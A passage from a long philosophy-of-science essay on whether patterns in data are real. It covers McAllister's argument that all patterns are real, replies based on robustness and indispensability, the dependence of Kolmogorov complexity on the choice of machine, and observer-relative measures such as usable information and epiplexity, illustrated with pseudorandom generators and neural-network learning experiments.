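McAllister also asks us to imagine one data set containing every observation scientists ever make. This set shows every possible pattern with some level of noise, and the order in which scientists made the observations can't affect which patterns are real. But projectibility doesn't depend on dates, since we can still ask whether a pattern found in one part of the data holds in the rest. We can also compare total description lengths for the whole set. Nearly half of all possible 900-dot pictures match any given frame in more than half its dots, but almost all of them take about as many bits to describe as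 the frame itself.

### Rearranging the noise

McAllister's argument against compression is more ingenious. Suppose that a device printed the alternating digits above and that other causes flipped two of them. Now keep the device as it is, but replace those other causes with ones that we choose. We could make them flip ten digits, so that the result is

0011 0001 0011 1011 0011

In this series, "0011" is wrong in two places and gives a description of 17 bits, while "01" is wrong in ten places and needs 25 bits. The device is still producing alternating digits, but compression now favours a pattern that no structure produced in the original series. McAllister concludes that how well a pattern compresses data depends on the noise that happens to come with it, and so is very weak evidence about whether a structure caused the pattern.

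This works only because we chose the flips with "0011" in mind. If ten flips fell at random, they would leave "0011" with two mistakes or fewer about once in 1,800 tries. In a series twice as long, twenty random flips would leave it with four mistakes or fewer about once in 3.8 million tries. The pattern "0011" is no longer bogus in the rearranged series, because whoever arranged the flips caused it.

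Dennett would also accept that "01" is not a pattern in the rearranged series. He says the same about bar code in frame F, although his program printed it. He defines a pattern by what is in the data, and denies that it must reveal the process that produced them. He printed other frames by scattering dots around five centres and then sharpening the edges with a simple filter. The result looks much like bar code, and he thinks it can be rational to describe it that way even if we know how he made it. He thinks people's behaviour may likewise be orderly without an equally orderly process in the brain.

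McAllister's argument succeeds against anyone who takes the best compression of a single data set as proof of what caused the data. This is a more serious problem for Ladyman and Ross than for Dennett, because they want to use real patterns to determine what scientists should say exists.

### Is everything a pattern of something?

McAllister then argues directly that all patterns are real. Since the world produces all the variation in a data set, he thinks some part of the world must produce any component we pick out, or the total would be undetermined. So what scientists call noise in one project can be evidence in another. Astronomers studying starlight used to ignore the lines that ozone in the Earth's atmosphere adds to its spectrum. The astronomer Elizabeth Griffin later used the same records to study how ozone levels changed during the twentieth century.

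The example is sound, but the general claim doesn't follow. Suppose a man steps on a scale and it reads 70 kilograms, of which 66 are his body and 4 his clothes. We can also write 70 as 100 minus 30. The man and his clothes determine the total, but nothing on the scale weighs 100 kilograms and nothing lifts it by 30. The ozone lines are like the clothes, because we can measure ozone in other ways. The coin-toss series, used as a pattern, is like the 100, because it corresponds to nothing in the thing being measured.

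If every data set contains every pattern, finding a particular one is also no evidence about the world, because the pattern would have been there whatever the world was like. The amount of noise that comes with a pattern does vary between data sets, which makes some patterns informative. But McAllister has already argued that noise can't count against a pattern.

He allows scientists to choose which patterns to study by mathematical form, noise level or anything else that suits their interests, as long as they don't treat the choice as a discovery about what is real. In his 2026 chapter he leaves open how many structures there are, since one structure might cause many patterns, although he doubts that this happens. In *The Ontology of Patterns in Empirical Data* (2010) he went further, arguing that distinct patterns are evidence of distinct structures, so that the world shows all possible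 structures.

### Several kinds of measurement

In *Autonomous patterns and scientific realism*, Brading replies to an earlier version of the argument. She grants that we can draw any line through the points on a graph and call the rest noise, but considers this trivial. She compares it with Newton's first law, on which a body moves uniformly unless a force acts on it. We could take any body as our standard of uniform motion and invent forces to explain how everything else moves, but it is a remarkable fact about the world that, with some choices, simple forces between bodies are enough. Similarly, some patterns, which Brading calls robust, reappear within stated limits on the noise, both when we repeat a procedure and when we use a different one.

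Ladyman develops the second kind of robustness through triangulation, the requirement that a real object be detectable by several kinds of measurement. His main example is the atom. The French physicist Jean Perrin calculated Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, from how tiny grains in a liquid thin out with height and from their jittering motion. He compared his results with values from sources as different as radioactivity and the blue of the sky, and all fell between about 6 and 7.5 × 10^23. The mathematician Henri Poincaré, who had doubted that atoms exist, wrote that he was convinced by the agreement "between results obtained by totally different processes".

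Perrin's result is hard to explain by rearranging noise. Someone could split each of his data sets to get a different number, but would need a different method for each, because whatever disturbs a count of grains under a microscope has nothing to do with radioactivity. Repeating one kind of measurement is weaker evidence, since the same disturbance may affect every repetition. Agreement between separately trained neural networks could also be a kind of triangulation, depending on how much the networks have in common.

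McAllister mentions agreement between patterns in different data sets, which he calls consilience, but sets it aside and refers readers to his earlier papers. One could object that we need a theory that already assumes atoms exist to tell us that the grains and the radioactivity measure the same number. But Perrin could treat atoms as a hypothesis. If there were no atoms, we would have no reason to expect the numbers to match. Brading accepts that deciding which patterns are robust involves some circularity, as does applying Newton's first law, but says that McAllister needs to show why it is harmful.

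Triangulation doesn't remove every choice. Ladyman notes that the number of tectonic plates depends on how geologists define a plate, but everyone agrees on the major ones.

### Which patterns can we do without?

Suñé and Martínez describe a method from algorithmic information theory that seems to choose the right split by mathematics alone. It describes a string in two parts, first a set in which the string is a typical member, and then the string's position in a list of that set. For the original twenty digits, the set could be all the series that differ from "01" repeated in exactly two places. This set has 190 members, so giving the position takes about 7.6 bits. For any string, there is a set for which the two parts together are no longer than the shortest program for the string, apart from a constant. The simplest such set captures the regularities, and the position captures the noise.

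They argue that this is not enough for science, because it finds all the regularities in the data at once, while scientists mostly study only some of them. Many genomes contain stretches of DNA, called CpG islands, where the base C is followed by G unusually often. These islands are an important pattern, but knowing where they are is not enough to write out the genome. A pattern may also include some accidents. In the worm *C. elegans*, clusters of the bases A and T recur about every ten bases in some regions of DNA. The interval is probably ten rather than twenty partly by accident, but biologists still need to know it.

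Their own test, indispensability, is whether a pattern adds information about the data beyond what a simpler pattern provides. Jones's and Brown's patterns both pass. Brown's adds information to bar code, and Jones's can't be redundant, because Brown's is not simpler than bar code. Both interpretations of Ella also pass, if neither contains all the information in the other. But the coin-toss series fails, because it carries no information about the twenty alternating digits. So the test allows many real patterns in the same data without allowing all of them.

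To exclude contrived patterns, Suñé and Martínez rely on their requirement that the data come from the world, but they defer the question of exactly what it rules out. McAllister's rearranged experiment is a difficult case because it would be a physical experiment with real measurements, but someone would have chosen the noise to produce a particular result. Excluding it requires a rule about how people may collect data, and McAllister would ask why such a rule should decide what exists.

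### Real patterns and perspectives

Perspectival realism holds that the world exists independently of our minds but that scientific knowledge always belongs to a particular historical and cultural setting. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her book *Perspectival Realism*, the philosopher Michela Massimi, one defender of the view, is a realist about phenomena that could occur in many experimental and theoretical circumstances. Creţu builds her version on real patterns.

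She distinguishes a research tradition from a perspective. A tradition is a set of broad assumptions about what kinds of things exist and how to test theories about them. A perspective is the more specific theory that a group of researchers holds at a given time. Scientists first authenticate a pattern within a tradition, by checking that it isn't an error or a freak result, and only then develop perspectives on what it is. Physicists could identify the positron, the electron's positively charged counterpart, from photographs of particle tracks before they agreed on its nature. Some treated it as a hole in a sea of electrons, a theory physicists later gave up while still accepting that positrons exist.

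Astronomers also classified stars before explaining the classes. Edward Pickering and Henry Norris Russell argued that the classes should depend only on the fat, thin and fluted lines in photographs of the stars' spectra, not on any theory of what caused the lines. Astronomers internationally accepted the scheme in 1910 and still use it with some changes.

Creţu calls such patterns perspective-independent, which is weaker than learner-independent, because authentication still relies on the assumptions of a tradition. This reliance violates McAllister's restriction that the test must not depend on the inquirers. Creţu replies that no inquiry could satisfy this restriction, since complete independence from human thought would require a "God's eye view". McAllister makes assumptions of his own, such as that structures cause patterns, so it seems fair to allow his opponents some too.

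Creţu's account fits Brown and Jones less well, because they disagree about which of Ella's actions belong to the pattern, rather than about the nature of one authenticated pattern. We can call the part on which their interpretations agree perspective-independent, but this leaves out the beliefs on which they differ. Different research traditions might also authenticate different patterns, and her distinction doesn't tell us how to choose between them.

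Brading doesn't think we always have to choose between patterns. Different patterns are robust in different contexts and for different interests, so she denies that robustness shows the world has a single structure. The ellipsoid and the tides are both robust patterns in the height of the sea, and which one we need depends on whether we are mapping the Earth or mooring a boat.

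## Is compressibility relative to the machine that does the compressing?

The reply to McAllister depended on counting bits, which requires choosing a language for the rules and a computer to follow them. If another computer gave a different count, the boundary between pattern and noise might depend on the choice of computer.

### Program length on a particular computer

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. At each step, it follows a fixed table of rules that determines what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next, based on its current state and the symbol in front of it. Most Turing machines do one job, such as adding two numbers. A universal Turing machine can do the job of any other Turing machine if its input starts with a description of that machine. A laptop with unlimited memory would be universal. Suñé and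 Martínez suggest thinking of a universal machine as a popular programming language, such as Python or JavaScript.

The Kolmogorov complexity of data D, written K_U(D), is the length of the shortest program that prints D on a universal machine U. Philosophers often leave out the subscript, but the choice of machine affects the length. All universal machines can compute the same things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* quotes a 1946 lecture in which the logician Kurt Gödel praised computability for having an "absolute" definition, one that does not depend on the formalism we choose. Program length does depend on the formalism. Printing "01" half a million times takes one short line in Python, but a longer program in a language that has no command for repetition.

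### Compressing any string to one bit

Petersen's *Composition as pattern* (2018) shows how much compressibility can depend on the choice of machine. Given a universal machine U and any string s longer than one bit, we can build a second machine, W, with s stored inside it. If W's input begins with 1, W prints s. If the input begins with 0, W removes the 0 and treats the rest as U would. W is still universal, because it can run every program for U with a 0 in front. But the program "1" makes W print s, so K_W(s) = 1.

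Suppose s is Dennett's frame F, with truly random noise. Then s almost certainly has no description on U much shorter than the bit map, but on W it has a one-bit description. Since anyone could build a machine like W for any other finite string, every finite string is patterned on some universal machine.

Dennett's demand for a general system of description doesn't rule out W, because W can describe all 2^900 frames and needs only one bit more than U for each of the others. Petersen remarks that Dennett either did not notice the problem or chose not to address it. The problem also affects *Real Pattern Emergence* (Aames 2021), which explains Dennett's criterion as requiring that a potential observer could in principle compress the data. If any universal machine counts as a potential observer, this condition excludes nothing.

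One response is to accept the result. In *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, Andersen (2024) discusses critics who invent perverse examples that meet the definition of a pattern, and argues that the bare definition should not rule particular patterns in or out. The same argument could apply to frame F on W. But accepting the result would mean giving up Dennett's claim that compressibility separates real patterns from bogus ones, and something else would have to separate them.

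### How far apart two machines can be

The invariance theorem limits how much compressibility depends on the choice of machine. For any two standard universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that K_U(D) and K_V(D) differ by at most c bits for all data D.

Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, proves this by emulation. Because U is universal, there is a program x that makes U behave like V. If we give U the program x followed by any input, it prints what V would print from that input alone. Now let p be the shortest program that makes V print D. Then x followed by p makes U print D, so

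K_U(D) ≤ length of x + K_V(D).

The program x depends on the two machines but not on D. Swapping the machines gives the same inequality in the other direction, so c is the length of the longer of the two emulators.

A "standard" universal machine can emulate any other machine by reading a fixed program followed by the other machine's input, unchanged. Some universal machines can't do this. For example, a machine that ignores every second digit of its input can compute everything that U can, but its programs are all twice as long. On that machine, a frame with more than about 11% noise would take more bits to describe than the bit map, however large the frame was.

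Suppose c is 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of ordinary text, which would be very short for an emulator. Bar code describes frame D, which has 900 dots and 1% noise, in about 100 bits on V, including some 30 for the rule. For U, the theorem guarantees only that the frame takes at most about 1,100 bits, which is more than the 900 bits of the bit map. So frame D could be patterned on V but not on U. Frame F could be patterned on U but not on V, since it might take hardly any bits on U and about 900 on V.

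The result is different for a frame of a million dots with 1% noise. Specifying the wrong dots takes about 81,000 bits on V, and the rule adds almost nothing. On U the frame takes at most 82,000 bits, compared with a million for the bit map. Both machines save more than 900,000 bits, and they differ by 0.001 bits per dot. If the data continued without end, both would use the same number of bits per dot.

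Even for a large frame, the two machines may not have to agree about compressibility, because the saving must also be large. In a million-dot frame with 48.5% noise, bar code saves only about 650 bits, which is less than c, so the machines could differ about whether the frame is compressible. With ten million dots, the saving would be about 6,500 bits and they would have to agree.

The theorem doesn't remove Petersen's problem, because the constant depends on which machines we compare. The constant eventually stops mattering if we fix two machines and then collect more data. But if we start with the data, someone can always build a machine like W on which those data are simple. Emulating U on W takes one bit, but emulating W on U takes about as many bits as s, because the emulator has to contain s.

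### Petersen's theory of objects

Petersen faces this problem because he uses compressibility to answer the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's question of when several things together make up one further thing. Some philosophers answer "never" and others "always". Van Inwagen answers that they do so only when their activity constitutes a life, so on his view there are people but no tables. Petersen wants a rule on which there is a table and a person, Robin, but no object made up of the two. On his theory, which he calls patternism, things compose a whole, very roughly, when together they form a real pattern.

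Petersen explains his view with a grid of pixels in 128 shades of grey, each of which takes seven bits. Most of the grid is random. A region that uses only 32 of the shades takes five bits per pixel, and a triangle of uniform grey takes hardly any bits at all. But compressibility isn't enough to make a region an object, since part of the triangle is compressible too. Petersen therefore requires the best compression of the whole grid to refer to the region separately. The best compression describes the triangle once, so a piece cut arbitrarily out of its middle is not an object.

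A lump of clay on a table fails for another reason. The best description of both is their separate descriptions plus a few bits to join them, so treating them as one thing saves nothing. A pyramid of similar wooden blocks passes, because one description of a block can serve for all of them. Both the pyramid and each block therefore exist.

Van Inwagen objected to an early version of patternism by pushing two quarters together and asking whether he had just made a new thing. Patternism implies that he had, since "the same again, next to it" is a very short description of the second coin. Petersen accepts this as a minor drawback of the theory and points out that van Inwagen doesn't believe quarters exist.

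The choice of machine affects some of these verdicts more than others. Treating the pyramid as one object saves many times the length of a block's full description, so any machine that isn't very different from ours will give the same result. The table and the clay fail to count as one object by only a few bits, because joining their descriptions takes the same few bits however large they are. A machine with a short code for "this table with this clay on it" would count them as one object. So, even given the theorem, the claim that strange objects do not exist depends more on the choice of machine than the claim that ordinary ones do.

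### Small machines, architectures and velocity

One of Petersen's answers is to prefer small machines. He cites the standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, which recommends fixing a universal machine whose table of rules has fewer than 30 entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. Suñé and Martínez agree that a small enough machine makes any bias negligible.

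Each entry in such a table is one of at most 59 instructions, so there are fewer than 2^172 tables. Fewer than 2^700 programs are shorter than 700 bits. If we agree on how to read the machines' inputs and outputs, these machines together can compress fewer than 2^872 of the 2^900 possible frames by more than 200 bits, or fewer than one in 200 million. So for almost any random frame, no small machine does what W does. But the choice between small machines could still decide cases like bar code in frame E, where the saving is at most 77 bits.

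The harder question is why a machine's smallness should matter to what exists. Petersen compares the preference for small machines with the preference for green over "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Green seems the more natural property, and a small machine seems more natural than one with a long string stored inside it. But Petersen admits that the example is complicated, because explaining what green things have in common seems to require referring to our own cognitive architecture. Counting the entries in a table is also only one way to measure a machine's size, and a small table does not guarantee short programs.

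Petersen has a more modest answer for people who find this unconvincing. Even if patterns existed only relative to a subject's computational architecture, they would not be relative to the subject's thoughts, because subjects can be wrong about what they could compress. Their senses give them imperfect data, and even with perfect data, nobody has a practical method that is sure to find a good compression. He suggests that "object" may be a word like "visible". What is visible depends on the kind of eye, but a person can't make something visible by believing that it is.

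He adds that members of one species have very similar architectures and so will agree about ordinary objects, which are highly compressible. He also expects the architecture of any evolved creature to be fairly natural, since a creature in a harsh environment needs to track the things that can affect it. This is plausible for predators and cliffs, but it gives us less reason to expect agreement on patterns that made no difference to survival, such as the sex difference in retinas.

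Petersen's comparison with velocity sums up this position. A passenger on a train may be still relative to the carriage and moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Both figures are objective, and we can always say which frame of reference we mean, though we usually don't because everyone assumes the Earth. Similarly, we can usually assume human hardware, and a universal machine can check by emulation that an object exists for another machine.

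The comparison between machines and frames of reference fits poorly with the preference for small machines. In physics, measuring velocity from the train is as legitimate as measuring it from the track, but a preference for small machines implies that something is wrong with W. If machines really are like frames of reference, we shouldn't expect any of them to be privileged.

### Müller's search for a natural machine

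Müller tried to find out whether mathematics alone could distinguish natural machines from unnatural ones. He worked with algorithmic probability, the probability that a machine prints a given string when coin tosses supply its program. The tosses produce a given n-bit program with probability 2^−n, so strings with short programs are more probable. For a string of a million coin tosses, the probability is about 2^−1,000,000 on an ordinary machine, but more than one half on a machine that, like W, has that string stored inside it.

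Müller wanted to average these probabilities over all universal machines, giving unnatural machines very little weight. He took being hard to emulate as a sign that a machine is unnatural. W emulates U after reading a single 0, but a program that makes U emulate W has to contain all of s.

He turned this into a random walk from machine to machine. The walk starts at a universal machine. Entering one digit into it gives a new computer, which responds to the rest of the input in its own way. Of the two computers that 0 and 1 lead to, at least one must be universal. If both are, a coin toss decides between them; otherwise the walk moves to the universal one. The same step is then repeated from there. The walk goes from W straight to U, but it has almost no chance of going from U to W. If in the long run it spent a fixed share of its time at each machine, wherever it started, those shares would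 be the natural weights.

Müller proved that the walk does not settle down. His proof uses a machine that reads its input in blocks of one digit, then two, then three and so on. If it comes to a block that consists only of zeros, it runs U on everything after that block. Such a block is always possible, so the machine remains universal however many other blocks it has read. But the probability that no block ever consists only of zeros is

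1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.29.

So the walk has at least a 29% chance of never returning to its starting point. In that case it moves forever through new machines, each of which requires a longer row of zeros than the last. Müller compares this machine to a computer virus because it emulates slightly changed copies of itself. Because the walk may never return, the long-run share of time it spends at each machine is zero.

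Leaving out the machines that keep the walk from settling helps only partly. Müller constructed an infinite set of machines on which the walk settles, by making every machine in the set return to one universal machine whenever a certain string appears in its input. But he had to choose the machine and the string, and different choices give different weights.

He also found a more general reason for the failure. If the output of every machine in a set is changed by the same reversible rule, such as swapping 0s and 1s, the machines still emulate each other just as before, so emulation cannot favour either set. If a set contained all such variants of its machines, every string would have to be as probable as infinitely many others, and the probabilities would add up to more than one unless they were all zero. If it contained only some of them, a changed set would be an equally good candidate.

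Müller interprets such a change as renaming the things that the strings describe. For example, to measure the complexity of the state of a gas in a box, we have to write that state as a string. We could list the particles' positions before or after their velocities, and we could use various number formats. Each choice gives a different string and may give a different complexity. Even for a Turing machine, we have to decide how to read the result from the tape, and the size of the machine's table doesn't determine that.

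Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the machine-dependence must fail. He proves this for his own method and argues for it in general. His argument is strong against anyone who wants to pick out the natural machine by mathematics alone, but weaker against someone who also appeals to physics, as Ladyman and Ross do when they ask what devices are physically possible. Mathematically, W and U are both just functions, but a physical copy of W has to store a million extra digits. Even so, we would still need a physical basis for weighing that extra memory against other features of a machine, such as its speed. In practice, theorists pick a machine and keep to it. Müller's later paper *Law without law* (2017) cites the invariance theorem as the reason for choosing an arbitrary universal machine and defining everything relative to it.

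### How much of the pattern comes from the interpretation?

Renaming also lets people put a pattern into data that had none. If we call a dot "normal" when it has the same colour as in frame F, and "odd" when it doesn't, then frame F consists of 900 normal dots, which takes very few bits to say. The complexity has moved into the definition of "normal", which takes 900 bits to state.

Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, proposes counting such hidden bits. He asks when a physical system really performs a computation. In his account, an interpretation of the system consists of two functions. One matches the system's physical states with the states of an abstract machine, and the other matches the machine's inputs with things we could do to the system. The interpretation must also be right about what would have happened with different inputs. Several interpretations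 can meet these conditions, so Millhouse ranks them by Kolmogorov complexity and prefers the simplest.

Someone could interpret a wall clock as playing a famous game of chess by matching each second with a position in the game. But the clock can't respond to a different move, so the interpretation is wrong about what would have happened if one had been played. The interpretation would also have to list every position, so the list contains the game and the clock contributes nothing. Millhouse notes in *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* (2018) that his criterion is a matter of degree and measures the complexity of an interpretation relative to that of the machine. A complicated computer can therefore have a longer interpretation than a simple one and still count as a real implementation.

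Millhouse applied the same idea to patterns in a 2021 paper, "Really Real Patterns". According to the Santa Fe Institute, where he worked at the time, he argued that the more complex the interpretation a pattern needs, the less real it is likely to be.

Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* explains that an interpretation is simple when the physical states it groups together resemble each other and differ from those in other groups.

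The Santa Fe Institute's example of a bogus pattern is a dead salmon. As a warning to neuroscientists, researchers put it in a brain scanner and found a signal that correlated with thinking about other people's perspectives. If a scan covers 8,000 small regions, it takes 13 bits to say which one contains the signal. A match that chance produces once in a thousand tries saves only about ten bits, so recording it doesn't compress the data.

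The same way of counting bits applies to changes of format. Dennett's hexadecimal version of frame B needs an interpretation only a few lines long. If somebody shuffled the 900 dots at random instead, the list that puts them back in order would take about 7,500 bits, far more than the frame itself. But if the same shuffle applied to every frame, and each had only 1% noise, compressing ten frames would save more bits than the list takes up. A complex interpretation is therefore a reason for doubt when it works only for the data that suggested it.

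Millhouse's criterion still depends on the choice of machine, because it measures interpretations by Kolmogorov complexity. On a machine that already stores the list for the shuffled dots, the interpretation takes one bit. Millhouse notes that changing the reference machine lengthens the shortest programs by at most a constant. As with Dennett's criterion, this limits the dependence on the machine but does not remove it. Millhouse's criterion does require the interpretation to be included in the count.

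### Which sense of objectivity survives

Compressibility remains opinion-independent. Once we fix the data and the machine, K_U(D) is a definite number, and a learner can be wrong about it.

Compressibility depends partly on the learner. "Frame D contains a pattern" is incomplete until we name a machine, just as "chocolate is poisonous" is incomplete until we say for whom. The complete claim, that frame D is compressible on machine U, is true or false regardless of anybody's capacities. We can leave the machine out when the saving is much larger than the length of the emulators between the machines we care about, because naming a different one of those machines would not change the answer. The cutoff for "much larger" is a convention of the kind McAllister objects to, but the saving in a million-dot frame with 1% noise is far above it.

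Prediction depends less on the machine. How often a stated rule is right about new data is unaffected by how many bits it takes to write the rule down. W prints frame F from a single bit, but storing F does not help anyone predict the next frame. In the million-dot frame with 48.5% noise, where compressibility could vary between two machines, someone who bet on bar code at every dot would win about 515,000 times, while someone who guessed would win about 500,000 times, give or take a few hundred. This is a good reason to keep both halves of the definition of a real pattern, since projectibility excludes stored strings that count as compressible only on a doctored machine.

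Whether learners share patterns depends on how much actual learners differ. The invariance theorem assumes that each machine can load an emulator of the other. Brains and neural networks have limited memory and time, so they may be unable to do that.

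## Can the same data be patterned for one learner and noise for another?

The invariance theorem has little bearing on learners with limited time, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs. A regularity that takes a billion years to compute counts as much as one that takes a second. Some learners can't run programs at all. A simple spam filter, for example, can only add up a score for each word in a message, whatever the input.

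### Information that a learner can use

Claude Shannon's standard measure of the information X carries about Y is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces our uncertainty about Y, assuming we make the best possible use of X. By this measure, an encrypted message can carry as much information for an eavesdropper as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited time could decrypt it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure that doesn't assume unlimited time.

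They start with a class V of predictors, such as all linear formulas or all networks of a certain design. Each predictor f receives a value x and assigns probabilities to the possible values of y. Its cost is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the value that occurred. This is 0 bits if it was certain and right, 1 bit if it gave 50%, and about 3.3 bits if it gave 10%. Write H_V(Y | X) for the lowest average cost that predictors in V can achieve when they see x, and H_V(Y | ∅) for the lowest when they don't. The usable information is the difference:

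I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

V must include predictors that ignore x, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) therefore calls usable information an "observer-relative generalization of Shannon information".

If we count only the network's yes-or-no answers, the quarter of a bit per patient that it saved on the retinal photographs is usable information in this sense. For the ophthalmologists, the photographs held no usable information before their short lesson and about 0.08 bits after it.

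Computation can increase usable information, but no processing of X can increase the Shannon information it carries about Y. Decrypting a message, for example, greatly increases the information that a reader can use. Usable information also depends on the direction of prediction, while Shannon information is the same in both directions. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is very hard, so the primes may hold far more usable information about the product than the product holds about the primes.

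### Parity

The parity of a string of random binary digits is whether it contains an odd or even number of ones. Without seeing the string, we can only guess its parity, so our uncertainty is one bit. Anyone who sees the string can count the ones and be certain. The string therefore carries one bit of Shannon information about its parity.

A linear predictor gives each digit a weight, adds up the weights of the digits that are 1, and turns the sum into a probability. No choice of weights helps it predict parity. The strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 have the parities even, odd, odd and even, so the parity is odd half the time whether the first digit is 0 or 1. The same is true of each digit in a longer string. Suppose the predictor gives the first digit a positive weight, so that it gives "odd" a probability of 60% when that digit is 1. Compared with a 50% prediction, this saves about 0.26 bits when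 the parity is odd and loses about 0.32 when it is even, and each happens half the time. Weighting several digits at once does no better. The best linear predictor always answers 50%, so the usable information is zero.

Adding a number that the predictor could not compute can make the information usable. For two binary digits x₁ and x₂, the parity is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, where 1 means odd. A linear predictor that also receives the product x₁x₂ can therefore get the parity right every time, although the product adds no Shannon information.

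The example also applies to compression. A list of a million random eight-bit strings, each followed by a parity bit, takes nine million bits to write out in full. A learner that can compute parity can leave out every ninth bit and save almost a million bits, while a linear learner saves nothing. By Dennett's criterion the list contains a pattern, since a more efficient description exists.

### Pseudorandom sequences

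A pseudorandom generator turns a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer string that looks random. One method is to encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key. The program is short, and anyone who has the seed can produce every digit.

For anyone who doesn't know the seed, the digits of a good generator are as unpredictable as coin tosses. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) gives the standard cryptographic definition, under which no efficient algorithm can tell the generator's output from truly random digits with more than a negligible advantage. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. The definition is equivalent to saying that no efficient algorithm can predict the next digit noticeably better than chance. Such generators exist only if there are one-way functions,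 which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers rely on one-way functions, but nobody has proved that they exist.

Suppose a generator with a 256-bit seed prints a million binary digits. An observer who knows the program and the seed can predict every digit, while one who knows only the program is right half the time, although their knowledge differs by only 256 bits. The second observer could try every seed, but there are about 10^77 of them, and a computer that tried a billion billion a second would need about 10^59 seconds. The universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. The invariance theorem does not help much here, because it does not limit how hard it is to find the shortest program.

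On Dennett's criterion, the million digits contain a pattern, because the program and its seed are a short description of them. But he also links patterns to recognition, which suggests the digits contain no pattern if nobody could ever recognise one in them.

Ladyman and Ross's definition depends on which devices are physically possible. The machine that printed the digits can compute them, so the pattern is real while the machine still holds the seed. But suppose the machine took its seed from a measurement of radioactive decay and then erased all record of it. A physically possible device could still contain the right seed by luck. If that is enough, their test adds little to Dennett's here, because for any short program, some possible device contains it by luck. If the device must also have a way of obtaining the seed, the pattern stopped being real when the machine erased it. The second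 reading fits their verificationism better, since nobody could then gather evidence that the digits came from a generator. Suñé and Martínez's version avoids the question because it measures only program length, so it counts the pattern as real whether or not the seed has been erased.

### Structure for a bounded observer

Finzi and colleagues use a limit on running time to separate the part of some data that an observer can learn from the part that remains noise. Their measure of the learnable part is epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". Let P be a program that assigns probabilities to the possible data X and runs within a time limit T. Choose the program P* for which this sum is smallest:

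length of P + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

This is the total description length from the discussion of Dennett's frames, L(M) + L(D | M), with a time limit. The epiplexity of X is the length of P*, and the time-bounded entropy is the average number of bits needed to encode the data given P*. Both are defined for a source of data rather than a single string, so the program has to be chosen before anyone knows the generator's seed.

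For three sources of a million digits, and an observer without time to search for seeds, the bits are roughly as follows.

| Source | Shannon entropy | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | very low |
| "01" repeated | 0 | about 0 | very low |
| Good generator, 256-bit seed | 256 | about 1,000,000 | very low |

To an observer without enough time to try all the seeds, the generator's output is noise, with almost no structure to learn. If the observer had time to try them all, the output's entropy would fall to about 256 bits.

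Limited time can also give an observer more structure to learn. In the Game of Life, for example, the best model for an observer that relies on gliders and eaters may be longer than the program that produced the data, because it has to describe how those objects behave. On this account, gliders belong to the ontology of learners that don't have time to do without them.

Epiplexity is hard to use in practice because nobody can search through all programs. Finzi and colleagues instead estimate it by training neural networks and adding up how much their prediction errors during training exceed the final level, so the estimate depends on what neural networks can learn. They also point out that a high value doesn't mean the structure is useful for a given task. *Compositional Objectives* (2026), which analyses a training method based on an approximation of epiplexity, likewise finds that a criterion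 for extracting structure doesn't necessarily make that structure useful.

### Weak generators

Many generators are much easier to predict than cryptographic ones. A linear congruential generator multiplies the previous number by a, adds c, and keeps the remainder after dividing by m. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, starting from 7, it produces 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12 and so on. The numbers alternate between odd and even, although the list looks haphazard.

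*(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) trained Transformers, the kind of network behind large language models, on sequences from such generators. When m was fixed, the networks learned to continue sequences with values of a and c that were not in the training data, for m as large as 2^32, by splitting m into factors and representing the numbers digit by digit. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) used generators that also scramble their numbers before outputting them. Transformers could still predict the outputs, even when the generator gave only one bit of each number, and they succeeded on tasks beyond the published attacks. The number of earlier outputs they needed grew as the square root of m.

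A person would find no pattern in most of these sequences, but the networks' success on new sequences shows that there is one.

### Which networks learn which rules

Experiments with formal languages show that some neural networks can also learn a pattern that others fail to learn from the same data. A formal language is a set of strings that follow an exact rule, such as all strings with an odd number of ones. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks these languages by the memory a machine needs to recognise them. The odd-ones rule, called parity, needs only two states, "odd so far" and "even so far". Reversing a string needs a stack, a memory that returns the last item first, and repeating a string needs a tape that the machine can read in any order.

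In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 networks on 15 such tasks. The training strings had up to 40 symbols and the test strings had 41 to 500, so a network could succeed only by finding a rule that also held for longer strings. Recurrent networks read one symbol at a time and update an internal state. The LSTM is a recurrent network with a more elaborate internal memory, which it can use for counting. A Transformer processes all the symbols together in a fixed number of layers. Some recurrent networks also had a stack or a tape. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the longer strings for the best of ten attempts with each design.

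| Task | Recurrent | With stack | With tape | LSTM | Transformer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52 | 50 |
| Reverse a string | 62 | 100 | 100 | 61 | 62 | 50 |
| Repeat a string | 50 | 53 | 100 | 58 | 53 | 50 |
| Sort symbols | 28 | 78 | 71 | 99 | 92 | 20 |

Some designs did not improve with more training data, even though they were large enough to fit the training strings perfectly. The networks that succeeded often used their memory as a programmer would. To reverse a string, for example, the network with a stack stored each symbol on it until the input ended, then took them off one by one.

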